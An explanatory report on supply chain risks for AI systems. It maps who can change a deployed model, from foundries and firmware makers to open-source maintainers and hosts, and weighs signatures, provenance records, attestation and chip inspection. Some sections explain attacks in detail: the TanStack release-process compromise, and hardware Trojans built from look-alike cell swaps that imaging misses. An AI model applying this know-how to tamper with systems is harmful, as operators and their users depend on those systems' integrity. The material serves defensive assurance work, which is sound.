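# Supply chain risks for AI hardware and software: who can change an AI system, and how to check that they have not

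## What an AI supply chain is and how suppliers can change a system

An AI supply chain is all the organisations and components, physical and digital, that go into building, delivering, running and updating an AI system. It includes the companies that design and make chips, the companies that build servers, the firms and volunteers who write open-source software, the developers who train models and the companies that host them. Many of these suppliers can change how the finished system behaves, some of them long after the sale. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs or relies on the system, has to decide whether to trust it, usually without having dealt with most of the people who worked on it.

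There is no agreed boundary for the AI supply chain. In *Supply chain*, an issue brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) includes all the physical and virtual resources needed to develop and deploy a model, even raw materials. Brackett also warns that too broad a definition dilutes priorities and too narrow a one misses risks. For an operator, the useful test is whether a supplier can change the system. Unlike a copper mine, which is also part of the chain, a developer of a small open-source package can sometimes change the system's replies.

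### From a reply down to the chip design

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft letters to its customers. The request for a letter goes first to a hosting service, which checks the account and picks a server. Either the model's developer or a cloud company may run this service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes both arrangements for the Claude models, which reach users through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon and Google, and run on three kinds of chip.

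The serving stack is all the software and hardware on the server that turn a request into a reply. It runs the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. The topmost program in the stack feeds the text to the model in small pieces called tokens, gets back a probability for each possible next token, draws one from the more likely candidates and repeats this until the letter is complete. Hosting providers usually write or adapt this program themselves, while an operator with its own servers usually takes it from an open-source project. The weights come from the model's developer or from someone who has tuned the model further. They determine the probabilities, but the serving program draws the tokens, so a fault in that program can spoil the output of a sound model.

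Libraries, collections of ready-made code, do the arithmetic on the weights. Companies and volunteers write them, and Brackett notes that nearly every AI system, including commercial frontier models, depends on open-source ones. A library passes its work to a driver, the program through which the operating system controls the accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic). The accelerator's designer normally supplies the driver and often the libraries closest to it, as NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, does with its CUDA software. Below the driver is firmware, low-level software that is stored on a device and starts and controls that device. The accelerator, network card and disks all have firmware, as does the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that can control the server remotely even when its main processor is off. Device makers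 supply the firmware, which often includes code from specialist firms.

Contract manufacturers, which build boards or servers for sale under other companies' names, generally make the server board. At least two companies produce the accelerator on the board. A chip designer designs the circuit, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures the chip. In its sustainability report, NVIDIA (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers; and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its products.

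Most AI chip companies own no factory because factories are expensive and risky to run. NVIDIA gives this reason in its annual filing to the US securities regulator, and adds that outsourcing manufacturing lets it concentrate on design, quality assurance, marketing and customer support. A foundry can spread the expense over many clients. TSMC's *Company Profile* reports 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. This makes assurance harder, because the company whose name is on the chip did not make it and has to test whether the foundry followed the design.

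*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, divides much the same ground into five layers: hardware, compute infrastructure, an "AI core" of data, algorithms and model, deployment, and integration with user interfaces. This scheme draws attention to the people who collected and labelled the training data. They never handle the insurer's request, and their work affects the reply only through the model's weights. In the workshop behind the report, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its own AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the accompanying survey, so the figure illustrates the problem but does not reliably measure how common it is.

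### Deliberate changes, compromised suppliers and mistakes

An unwanted change has one of three causes: the supplier acts deliberately, an attacker compromises the supplier, or the supplier makes a mistake. The defences differ by cause, even when the change occurs at the same layer of the supply chain.

The most worrying deliberate change is sabotage. Areno (2020), in the Intel white paper *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, describes a chip that meets every requirement but also has a hidden function triggered by a particular input. Testing may not find it, because trying every possible input is usually impossible. Yet none of the five notable incidents that Plexal and GCSCC list involves a supplier sabotaging its customers. The documented deliberate changes tend to be commercial. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming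 tool, from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a notice in the product explained the decision, but users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The change was neither malicious nor secret, but until then anyone who relied on the default was using a different configuration from the one they would have tested in February.

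When an attacker compromises a supplier, customers receive the attacker's work through the supplier's normal channels. In 2020 hackers put malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many governments and corporations use, gaining access to thousands of networks. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and agencies of seven other countries, cites an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024. People who installed it also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on their machines. A change made by a rogue employee also counts as a compromise, since the company did not intend it. Areno treats insiders as a threat at every stage of a chip's life.

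Mistakes can alter behaviour just as much. In August and September 2025, three faults that Anthropic described as infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second was a configuration error that made very improbable tokens likely, so a few users who wrote in English got Thai characters in the answer. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, and it sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests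 through Amazon and stayed below 0.0004% through Google, so a customer who tested Claude on one service would have learned little about the other.

The cause of a change determines which precautions can work. A contract may deter a supplier from quietly cutting quality, but it does not stop an intruder. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of catching a mistake, which nobody has tried to conceal, but a much poorer chance of catching a hidden function that runs only when triggered. The symptoms seldom reveal the cause. In both of its episodes, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in user feedback, even with access to its own servers and change logs, and an outside operator has much less information.

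### Before and after delivery

Areno divides a chip's life into seven stages: concept, design, integration of other firms' parts, fabrication, testing, provisioning (the loading of keys and settings) and deployment. Someone can tamper with the chip at any stage. Deployment includes the journey to the customer, when an attacker could physically alter a product after its most thorough tests. The operator can inspect the product for changes made before delivery, though a hidden function may lie dormant for years.

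Suppliers can change a system after delivery by issuing updates. A foundry cannot redraw a circuit that it has shipped, but the device maker can replace the firmware that controls the circuit, and developers often release new versions of drivers and libraries. An inspection on arrival cannot detect these later changes. Refusing updates is not a safe alternative, because updates also fix security holes. New Zealand's NCSC advises operators to keep software and its dependencies (the packages that a program needs to run) up to date with patches.

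A customer uses a hosted model over a network, while the provider keeps the weights and serving stack. The provider can therefore change the weights, the serving program or the standing instructions without sending the customer a file that would reveal the change. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that asked for shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The change did not affect customers who called the models directly, without Claude Code.

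### Harm to behaviour, secrecy and availability

Security specialists usually sort harm into losses of integrity, confidentiality and availability, and New Zealand's NCSC does the same for AI. An AI system loses integrity mainly when its behaviour changes so that it gives wrong outputs, either always or only on certain inputs. It loses confidentiality when someone steals its weights or data. In 2022, for example, attackers posted a package under the name of a component of the PyTorch library and used it to collect data from the machines of people who installed it. A system loses availability when it stops working.

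A single intrusion can do all three kinds of damage, since code that can read a server's memory can often write to it or crash it. Changes to behaviour are the hardest of the three for an operator to judge, because a system with altered outputs keeps running and looks healthy. Shortages, tariffs and export controls are a separate problem, since they affect whether an organisation can get chips rather than whether a system does what it should.

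### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A few cryptographic tools recur at every layer, and a small example can introduce them. Suppose a developer publishes a loader, a short program that reads weights into memory, and an operator wants to install it.

The developer runs the finished file through a hash function to get a short fingerprint called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file. Changing a single character of the loader produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer then computes a signature from the hash and a private key, a secret number that only the developer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

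The operator downloads the loader, computes its hash, and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. If someone has swapped the file on the download site, the check fails. Many sites also post the hash beside the file. Comparing the two hashes catches a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the posted hash as well.

The signature does not show how the loader was built. To check that, the operator needs a provenance record, a signed statement of where, how and from what source a file was built. The service that builds the loader can issue this record automatically, listing the loader's hash, the source code repository and the build instructions. The operator can then reject any loader that did not come from the expected build, even if it is signed.

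All this applies to a file before it runs. Once the loader is running on a server, perhaps in another company's data centre, the operator can ask for an attestation, a signed report in which a device lists the hardware, firmware and software it is running. In a typical scheme, the server hashes each piece of software before starting it, and a security chip signs the list of hashes with a key that stays inside the chip. The operator then checks that the loader's hash is in the list. Vendors use the word "attestation" for different things. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* uses it for provenance records, so a buyer told that a product "has attestation" should ask which kind.

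Each of these checks depends on something the operator has not checked. The operator needs the developer's true public key to test the signature, and has to trust the security chip and the first code the server runs to believe the attestation. A component that the operator assumes is correct, and from which the other checks start, is called a root of trust. It also comes from a supplier. Areno's list of attacks on chips includes an insider loading weak keys in place of proper ones. Someone who could work out such a key could forge attestation reports that pass the check.

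The table shows whether the loader would pass if the operator compared its hash with the posted one, checked its signature and required a provenance record from the expected build service.

| What goes wrong | Posted hash | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The download damages the file | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An attacker replaces the file and the posted hash | Passes | Fails | Fails |
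| An attacker steals the private key, signs a file built elsewhere and posts its hash | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| An attacker slips code into the expected build before signing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The developer makes a mistake, or hides a function in the loader | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key approved the file, not that the file is safe. New Zealand's NCSC likewise notes that hashes and signatures on data verify integrity only against the source, so they do not detect changes made before publication. GitHub warns that its provenance records are "not a guarantee that an artifact is secure".

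Attackers have already used a genuine release process to publish malicious code with valid provenance records, which state where a package came from. On 11 May 2026 they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers. *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security company CybelAngel, calls this the first documented case of malicious packages with valid provenance on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), by the maintainers of the provenance standard SLSA, traces the method. The attackers submitted a proposed change to the project, and code in the proposal ran inside the trusted repository. That code planted files in a store that the real release process later reused, and from within that process it took the credential for publishing to npm. The provenance records on the malicious packages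 named the correct repository and release process, so an operator who checked them would still have installed the malware.

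## Counting the parties who can change an AI system

Operators who installed the malicious TanStack packages had trusted the library's developers and, without knowing it, everyone else who could get code to run inside its release process. An operator can choose sensible checks only after working out which parties the system depends on. A party here is a person or organisation that can change the system, or whose compromise would let an attacker change it.

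New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to identify their suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors, and warns that ownership and control can change over time. An operator can learn little from these commercial roles about what each party can do to a system. For example, a server reseller and a volunteer who maintains a software library can do very different things to it. The operator therefore needs to ask five questions about each component.

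### Making the list

1. What is the component? Working down from a reply to the chip design finds most of them. The list should also include services that never run on the server but supply what does, such as the site that distributes the weights.
2. Who supplies it? This means whoever can issue a new version, who may not be the company on the invoice. Since suppliers change hands, each answer needs a date.
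3. What can the supplier alter? Some suppliers can change the replies, while others can only read data or cut off the service.
4. Can the supplier still alter it after delivery, and by what route? A foundry cannot. A device maker can if the operator installs its updates, and a host can at any moment.
5. Who would notice? It might be the operator, the supplier, other customers or nobody.

NVIDIA, for example, supplies the driver for its accelerators, and a changed driver could alter results or read data in the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA can issue a new version after delivery, but the change takes effect only when somebody installs it. Customers everywhere would complain if the new driver crashed, but they might not notice for months if it slightly altered the arithmetic.

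The fifth question often has an uncomfortable answer. In the 2024 attack that put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, an AI library for analysing images, outsiders raised the alarm. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) describe the attack in a study of developers' security discussions, also titled *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. Developers on GitHub reported a discrepancy in the published package, and developers of projects that depended on it, such as the image-generation tool ComfyUI, found the miner in their own applications. The miner was easier to notice because many people used the package and mining takes a lot of computing power. A subtle change to the replies one customer receives would have been much harder to spot.

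Once the rows are complete, the operator sorts them by supplier. NVIDIA may appear in half a dozen rows, for the chip, its firmware, the driver and several libraries, but it counts as one party.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants to draft its letters with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the weights in July 2026 and also sells access to the model over a network, as Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* describes. The insurer can buy access from Moonshot, run the weights on rented accelerators, or run them on its own server.

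If Moonshot hosts the model, it can change the system without the insurer seeing, as any host can. Moonshot also has suppliers, most of whom the insurer cannot name. Some hosts publish partial lists of their suppliers. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, as of 9 July 2026, names 19 outside companies that process customer data. Seventeen of them do so for customers who call OpenAI's models from their own software, and six supply cloud infrastructure. The list is a privacy document and a poor substitute for a list of parties who can change the system. It includes customer-support firms with no obvious way to change a model, and omits foundries, firmware suppliers and open-source maintainers.

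The host may also be a different company from the developer. The French developer Mistral AI announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that its platform would offer GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A customer using the model there depends on Z.ai for the original weights and on Mistral for what happens to them afterwards. Customers may not hear of changes further down the supply chain. Schneider's *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (2025) reports that Mistral had promised to notify customers of any change to its list of data processors, then narrowed the promise to additions and replacements. In the same revision, Mistral added the United States to the places where it handled personal data on Google's cloud, a change the new promise would not have covered.

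The list changes if the insurer rents accelerators and runs the model itself. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented NVIDIA H100 accelerators with SGLang, an open-source serving program. If the insurer did the same, Moonshot could not change the insurer's copy of the weights after the download. SGLang's maintainers would replace Moonshot's engineers as suppliers of the serving program, and Hyperstack would join the list because it controls the machines. The choice of accelerator also affects who supplies the software. Kimi K3's weights use a compact number format, and the standard code for that format targets a newer generation of NVIDIA chips, so the H100s needed different code, called Marlin.

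The insurer could use vLLM, another open-source serving program, on its own server. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives one command for a machine with eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X accelerators. The command includes a setting that lets the server run program code shipped with the model, so Moonshot can supply code as well as weights. It also names the model's online repository but not a version, so a fresh machine downloads whatever the repository holds that day. The server can also use a small draft model from another company, Inferact, to guess the next few tokens for the large model to check. If vLLM does the checking correctly, a bad draft model should only slow the replies down.

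Several parties write the serving program. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) listed Moonshot, NVIDIA, AMD and the wider community among those finishing the code for Kimi K3. Libraries add more parties. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* gives instructions from Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, for running an earlier Moonshot model. It allows any version of the transformers library from 4.57.1 up to, but not including, 5.0.0, so a new installation may use a release newer than the instructions.

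The table sets out who could make each change.

| What changes | Hosted by Moonshot | Rented accelerators | Insurer's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Moonshot, at any time | Moonshot before the download; afterwards the insurer's administrators or the cloud company | Moonshot before the download; afterwards the insurer's administrators |
| Serving program | Moonshot, at any time | SGLang's maintainers, when the insurer updates | vLLM's maintainers, when the insurer updates |
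| Libraries and drivers | Their authors, when Moonshot updates | Their authors, when the insurer or the cloud company updates | Their authors, when the insurer updates |
| Server firmware | Device makers, when Moonshot or its data centre updates | Device makers, when the cloud company updates | Device makers, when the insurer updates |
| Parts inside the server | Data-centre staff | The cloud company's staff | The insurer's staff and repair technicians |
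| Chip circuit | Designer and foundry, before delivery | Designer and foundry, before delivery | Designer and foundry, before delivery |
| Who could notice replaced weights | Moonshot | The insurer, by comparing hashes on a machine that the cloud company controls | The insurer, by comparing hashes |

Running its own server removes the host and the cloud company from the insurer's list, either of which could change the system at any time without asking. It adds repair technicians, and open-source maintainers whose changes take effect only when the insurer updates its software. The insurer's own administrators now hold most of the power that Moonshot's engineers had. The insurer also loses the server inspections that a competent cloud company does, and may not know how to do them itself. The chip designer, the foundry and Moonshot, as the model's trainer, stay on all three lists. If Moonshot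 had trained a hidden behaviour into the weights, every deployment would have it.

The list for the insurer's own server will probably look the longest, because the insurer has to fill it in. Moonshot's service also depends on drivers, libraries and firmware, but the insurer does not see them. It is more useful to compare how many parties can change each system without any action by the insurer. The insurer's own server has the fewest such parties, if the insurer can keep intruders out of it.

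### Why packages are not parties

The software part of the list can be enormous. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured it for a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together cover data collection, training, serving and the general tools underneath. They started with the jobs such a system needs done, such as storing models or scheduling training runs, and used a language model to propose projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, confirmed its use in production. Finally, they checked that every job had at least one project and pinned each project to a released version.

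The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Those packages depend on others, and following the chains to the end gives 11,508 packages. They add another 309 million lines, nearly four times as many as the projects themselves contain, for a total of about 392 million.

In some ways this is an undercount. Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++, and their line count excludes code that a project copied in from elsewhere. They also left out accelerator drivers, which load only when the system runs, and did not study firmware or hardware. For many operators, though, the total is much too high. An insurer that only runs a finished model has no use for the tools that label data and schedule training. The figures cover building and running an AI system from end to end, so an operator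 still has to count its own packages.

The count of 11,508 packages is not a count of parties, because one company can publish hundreds of packages, and one package can have several maintainers, each able to release a new version. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) counted maintainers for npm, the JavaScript registry. It found that the average package relied, directly or indirectly, on code published by 40 maintainers, and that more than 600 highly popular packages relied on code from at least 100. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) counted packages for Python and found that anyone who installed one was implicitly trusting 14 others on average. Both studies are old, and they cover different registries, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a valid ratio of maintainers to packages.

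A company that runs a registry or a build service can affect everything that passes through it, even if the company publishes no packages itself. Cesarano and Monperrus note that automated release systems hold the credentials for publishing packages, models and container images (ready-made bundles of software), so one break-in can affect all of them. They trace the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a Python package, to such a system.

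### Fifty suppliers with a 1% risk each

Suppose an operator sorts its list and finds 50 parties, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. Suppose also that the compromises are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely. These numbers are invented. Each party has a 0.99 chance of getting through the year, so the chance that all 50 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, and

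chance of at least one compromise = 1 − 0.99^50 = 1 − 0.605 ≈ 39%.

A risk that looks negligible for any one supplier is substantial across all of them, but the result depends heavily on the chance guessed for each party. A guess of 0.1% lowers the result to about 5%, and a guess of 3% raises it to 78%. The result also depends on what the operator counts. If it entered 11,508 packages as separate parties, the formula would make a compromise look practically certain. Even if a supplier is compromised, the operator may be unaffected because it may never install the bad version.

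The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the parties are independent, because they can share suppliers of their own. Suppose ten of the 50 parties publish through the same build service, and their entire 1% risk comes from that service. The service and the other 40 parties then make up 41 independent sources of risk. The chance of at least one compromise falls to about 34%, but the chance that ten or more parties are compromised in the same year rises from about one in 14 billion to 1%.

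Sharing a supplier can also undo a safeguard. If a malicious change gets through only when both the developer and an outside reviewer are compromised, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, then both will be compromised in one year in 10,000, provided the two risks are independent. But if both use the same login provider, an attacker who takes over that provider may compromise both. In that case, the chance that both are compromised is at least as high as the chance that the provider is taken over.

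### How concentrated the suppliers are

Software supply chains are highly concentrated. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 packages related to language models on npm and PyPI, the main Python registry. About 99.3% of them had fewer than five other packages depending directly on them. The most used package, `openai`, which lets programs call OpenAI's models, had 1,891. The top five packages accounted for 37.3% of all downstream chains.

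Hu and colleagues used the same map to trace 180 known vulnerabilities. Two steps downstream, the average number of affected packages was 142 but the median was only five, because a few flaws in central packages raised the average. These figures measure how far a flaw could reach. An attacker could exploit fewer systems than that, since a program may never run the faulty part of a library.

Many of the shared suppliers make general-purpose software. General tools for running, deploying and monitoring programs contain 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the 48-project stack. Data collection, training and serving all depend on these tools, so an attacker who compromises one of them can reach all three without changing any AI-specific software.

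The flat 1% also doesn't account for attackers choosing their targets. A package with 1,891 dependents is more worth attacking than one with two, but it probably also has more people watching it and better-protected accounts. Popularity may therefore raise or lower a supplier's risk, and in either case it increases the damage if an attack succeeds.

Beside each party on the list, the operator should note the registries, build services, cloud companies and foundries that it shares with others, and start with those that recur most often. In the example with 50 independent suppliers, dropping one supplier lowers the yearly risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. When suppliers share a build service, securing that service removes the only likely cause of ten compromises at once.

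### Collusion between stages of the chip supply chain

Parties can also fail together because they collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, sets out a way to analyse this for chips. It takes Areno's seven stages of a chip's life, from concept to deployment, and adds an eighth, end of life, because discarded chips often end up in new hardware.

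The analysis has five steps. The analyst decides what the adversary wants, picks a threat that would achieve it, finds the stages where that threat is possible, ranks the possible groups of colluding adversaries by severity, and weighs the cost of securing each stage. The paper scores severity from 0 to 10 but gives no formula. The analyst assigns 10 to the case where all the relevant adversaries collude, then removes them one at a time and judges how far the severity drops.

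In one of the paper's two case studies, the adversary wants to insert a hardware Trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit. Three parties could do this: the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines the design with ready-made parts from other firms. If all three collude, the severity is 10. It drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, where it is easier to find. Collusion increases the severity partly because more adversaries insert more Trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one escapes detection. Testers cannot insert a Trojan, but a compromised tester could let one through, so the paper treats testing as critical too.

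The scores rank the groups but, according to Rekhi and colleagues, do not show how much worse one group is than another, so it would be wrong to call an 8 a third more dangerous than a 6. The researchers deliberately made the scale relative because one analyst may care most about how long an attack takes and another about its chance of success. The scores also do not account for how likely collusion is. A plot involving the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer scores highest, but it may be the least likely because people in several companies would have to keep a secret.

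For an AI system, removing one party at a time is more useful than the scores. If Moonshot hosts Kimi K3, Moonshot alone can replace the weights. If the insurer runs the model on its own server, Moonshot would need either help from someone who can write to the disk or for the insurer to download the model again. An operator can go through the whole list this way and focus most on changes that one party can make alone.

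According to the paper's other case study, on the theft of chip designs, a foundry sees designs from chip companies all over the world, and this experience helps it work out a design that the owner has deliberately obscured. Foundries are also among the most widely shared suppliers in the AI supply chain. The insurer could buy both NVIDIA and AMD accelerators to avoid depending on a single chip company, but TSMC makes the main processors for both.

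## Checking chips for changes made in design or manufacture

A hardware Trojan can enter a chip during design or manufacture, so an insurer that buys accelerators from two chip companies still does not know whether the designs were free of Trojans or whether the foundry followed them. The two stages need different checks. A check on manufacture compares the finished chip with the designer's files, so it can find only changes made after those files were complete.

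### Who could insert a Trojan at each stage

A chip company usually licenses ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and combines them with its own circuits. Engineers describe the design in a language much like a programming language, and design tools translate the description into logic cells, small standard circuits that each do one simple operation. Other software then places the cells and draws the wires between them to produce the layout, a file with the exact shape of every layer of the chip. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which it projects light onto the silicon, and prints many chips at once on a disc called a wafer. Other firms often package and test the chips.

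| Stage | Who could insert a Trojan | Which chips would carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit blocks | The block's supplier | Every chip that uses the block |
| The company's own design | A rogue employee, or the company itself | Every chip of that design |
| Design tools | The tool's maker, or someone who tampers with the tool | Every chip the tool affects, perhaps at several companies |
| Layout | Anyone who can edit the file before the foundry makes masks | Every chip made from that file |
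| Masks | Staff of the foundry or mask maker | Every chip printed with that mask |
| Fabrication | Foundry engineers who alter the process | All wafers or selected ones |
| Packaging | Staff who swap in an altered chip | Selected chips |
| Testing | Nobody, but dishonest testers could let an altered chip through | Whichever chips they pass |

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) counts the designer, the supplier of a licensed block, the foundry and anyone who intercepts the files as possible attackers, and notes that an attack often needs only one of them. Even one person may be enough. In an experiment at Tallinn University of Technology, described in Eurasia Review's *Threat Of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than Thought*, researchers played a single rogue engineer at a foundry. They used a standard feature of design software for making small late repairs to a finished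 layout. Once they had worked out the method, they inserted four Trojans in just over an hour.

### Why tests rarely set off a Trojan

Most Trojans have a trigger circuit that detects some rare condition and a payload that does the harm when the condition occurs. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes an example that researchers at the University of Florida planted in a small encryption block. The trigger detects a particular sequence of three bytes, and the payload then leaks the secret key one bit at a time through a status light.

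A three-byte trigger has 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible values, so random data has about six chances in 100 million of setting it off in any one clock cycle. Engineers who simulate a design before manufacture could easily miss it, because simulations run far more slowly than real chips. A finished chip that checked a billion random sequences a second would hit the trigger about 60 times a second, but the attacker can make the trigger longer. With eight bytes, the same chip would take about 585 years on average to hit the right one of 2^64 possible values. Factory tests don't help much either, because engineers choose the test inputs to expose defects in the circuit they intended to build, rather than to find circuitry added without their knowledge.

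A trigger can also be independent of the data. The laboratory Trojans in *FINN-Tro* (2026), which target accelerators running small image models, count how many times the model has run. Some swap the scores of two answers on every Nth run, and others do so on every run from the Nth onward, so a test that ends before the Nth run will not detect either kind.

### Reviewing the design

A reviewer with the design files can look for a Trojan without setting it off. The Florida team used VeriChat, its AI assistant for hardware security engineers, which runs checking tools on a design file. One tool counted the memory elements in the encryption block and found several that such a block should never need. A simulation with the exact trigger then showed the key leaking, and a formal check, which proves mathematically whether a design has a stated property, confirmed that secret data could leak. The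 same team designed, planted and found the Trojan, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well VeriChat would find someone else's. The block was also small, and a few extra memory elements would be much harder to notice in a large circuit that already has thousands.

Machine learning can search a design more broadly. In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to label each wire in a circuit as part of a Trojan or not. On 16 public test circuits, it correctly labelled an average of 98.47% of the Trojan wires and 98.14% of the normal ones. Mislabelling the remaining 1.86% of normal wires would produce about 18,600 false alarms in a design with a million of them, and AI accelerators have far more than a million wires. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey that uses an open-source NVIDIA accelerator as its case study, finds that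 design checking still depends on labour-intensive simulation and formal methods.

The reviewer must also be honest and have access to the files. A chip company can review a block that it licenses if the supplier discloses enough of the design. But Warnecke and colleagues point out that if the designer is the attacker, the attacker would normally also do the formal checks. The buyer of a finished accelerator usually gets neither the source files nor the layout.

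### Measuring power and timing

Even a dormant Trojan may draw a little power or slow a nearby signal. Engineers can compare a chip's power use and timing with those of a chip they know to be clean, often called a golden chip. These measurements do not damage the chip, so engineers can test every chip in a delivery.

Two chips of the same design always differ slightly, and this variation can hide a small Trojan. There may also be no golden chip (one known to be free of Trojans) to compare against. If the Trojan was in the design or the mask, every chip has it and comparing them shows no difference. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends electrical and power tests as a routine precaution because they are cheap, but not as a substitute for physical inspection.

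### Comparing a chip with its layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried physical inspection on four research chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. Smaller numbers denote newer processes with smaller circuits. The researchers assumed that the design was clean and that the attacker was the foundry or someone handling the files or chips in transit.

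The "red team" could not alter chips that already existed, so it altered the layout files instead. It made ten changes for each chip, at random positions. In four, the chip had a logic cell where the altered file showed only filler, and in the other six, it had a different type of cell from the one in the file. Anyone comparing the chip with the file would see what looked like tampering by the foundry.

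The "blue team" did not know what the changes were or where to look. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to reach the cells, which destroyed the chip. It then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the layout and compared the two cell by cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
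| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 30 on the three older processes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, but its results table adds up to 517 in 3.41 million. On either count, a person could check every alarm by eye. Dirt was a particular problem, since a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

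These are good results for detecting a foundry attack, but the red team chose its changes at random. A real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see.

### Changes that imaging can miss

Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to find out whether the blue team had missed three changes because the pictures were poor or because the cells really looked alike. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples to find the usual positions of its metal contacts, which show up as bright dots. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions.

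In the 28 nm library (the set of standard cells available to the designer), five pairs of cells had identical contact patterns. The 90 and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each. The 65 nm library had none, but its closest pairs had a similarity score of 0.97, where 1 means identical. Most of the look-alike pairs were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Because some cells look identical, better pictures would remove only some of the errors.

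The researchers then laid out a processor core with a backdoor made only of such swaps. Replacing two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, was enough to make the core treat every program as having the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the chips, but relied on existing pictures of the same cells to show that an inspector would see nothing wrong.

Their comparison method found all 24 replaced cells in the 2023 test, including the three the blue team had missed, and cut false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. At 65 nm, however, it gave more than 5,000 false alarms because bright flaws in the pictures resembled contacts.

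Designers can avoid most of this problem with little effect on the chip. When the researchers told the design software not to use the nine confusable cell types in the 28 nm library, the chip's area grew by 0.013%, and the timing and power overheads were below 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but the design would no longer contain a look-alike for it to replace.

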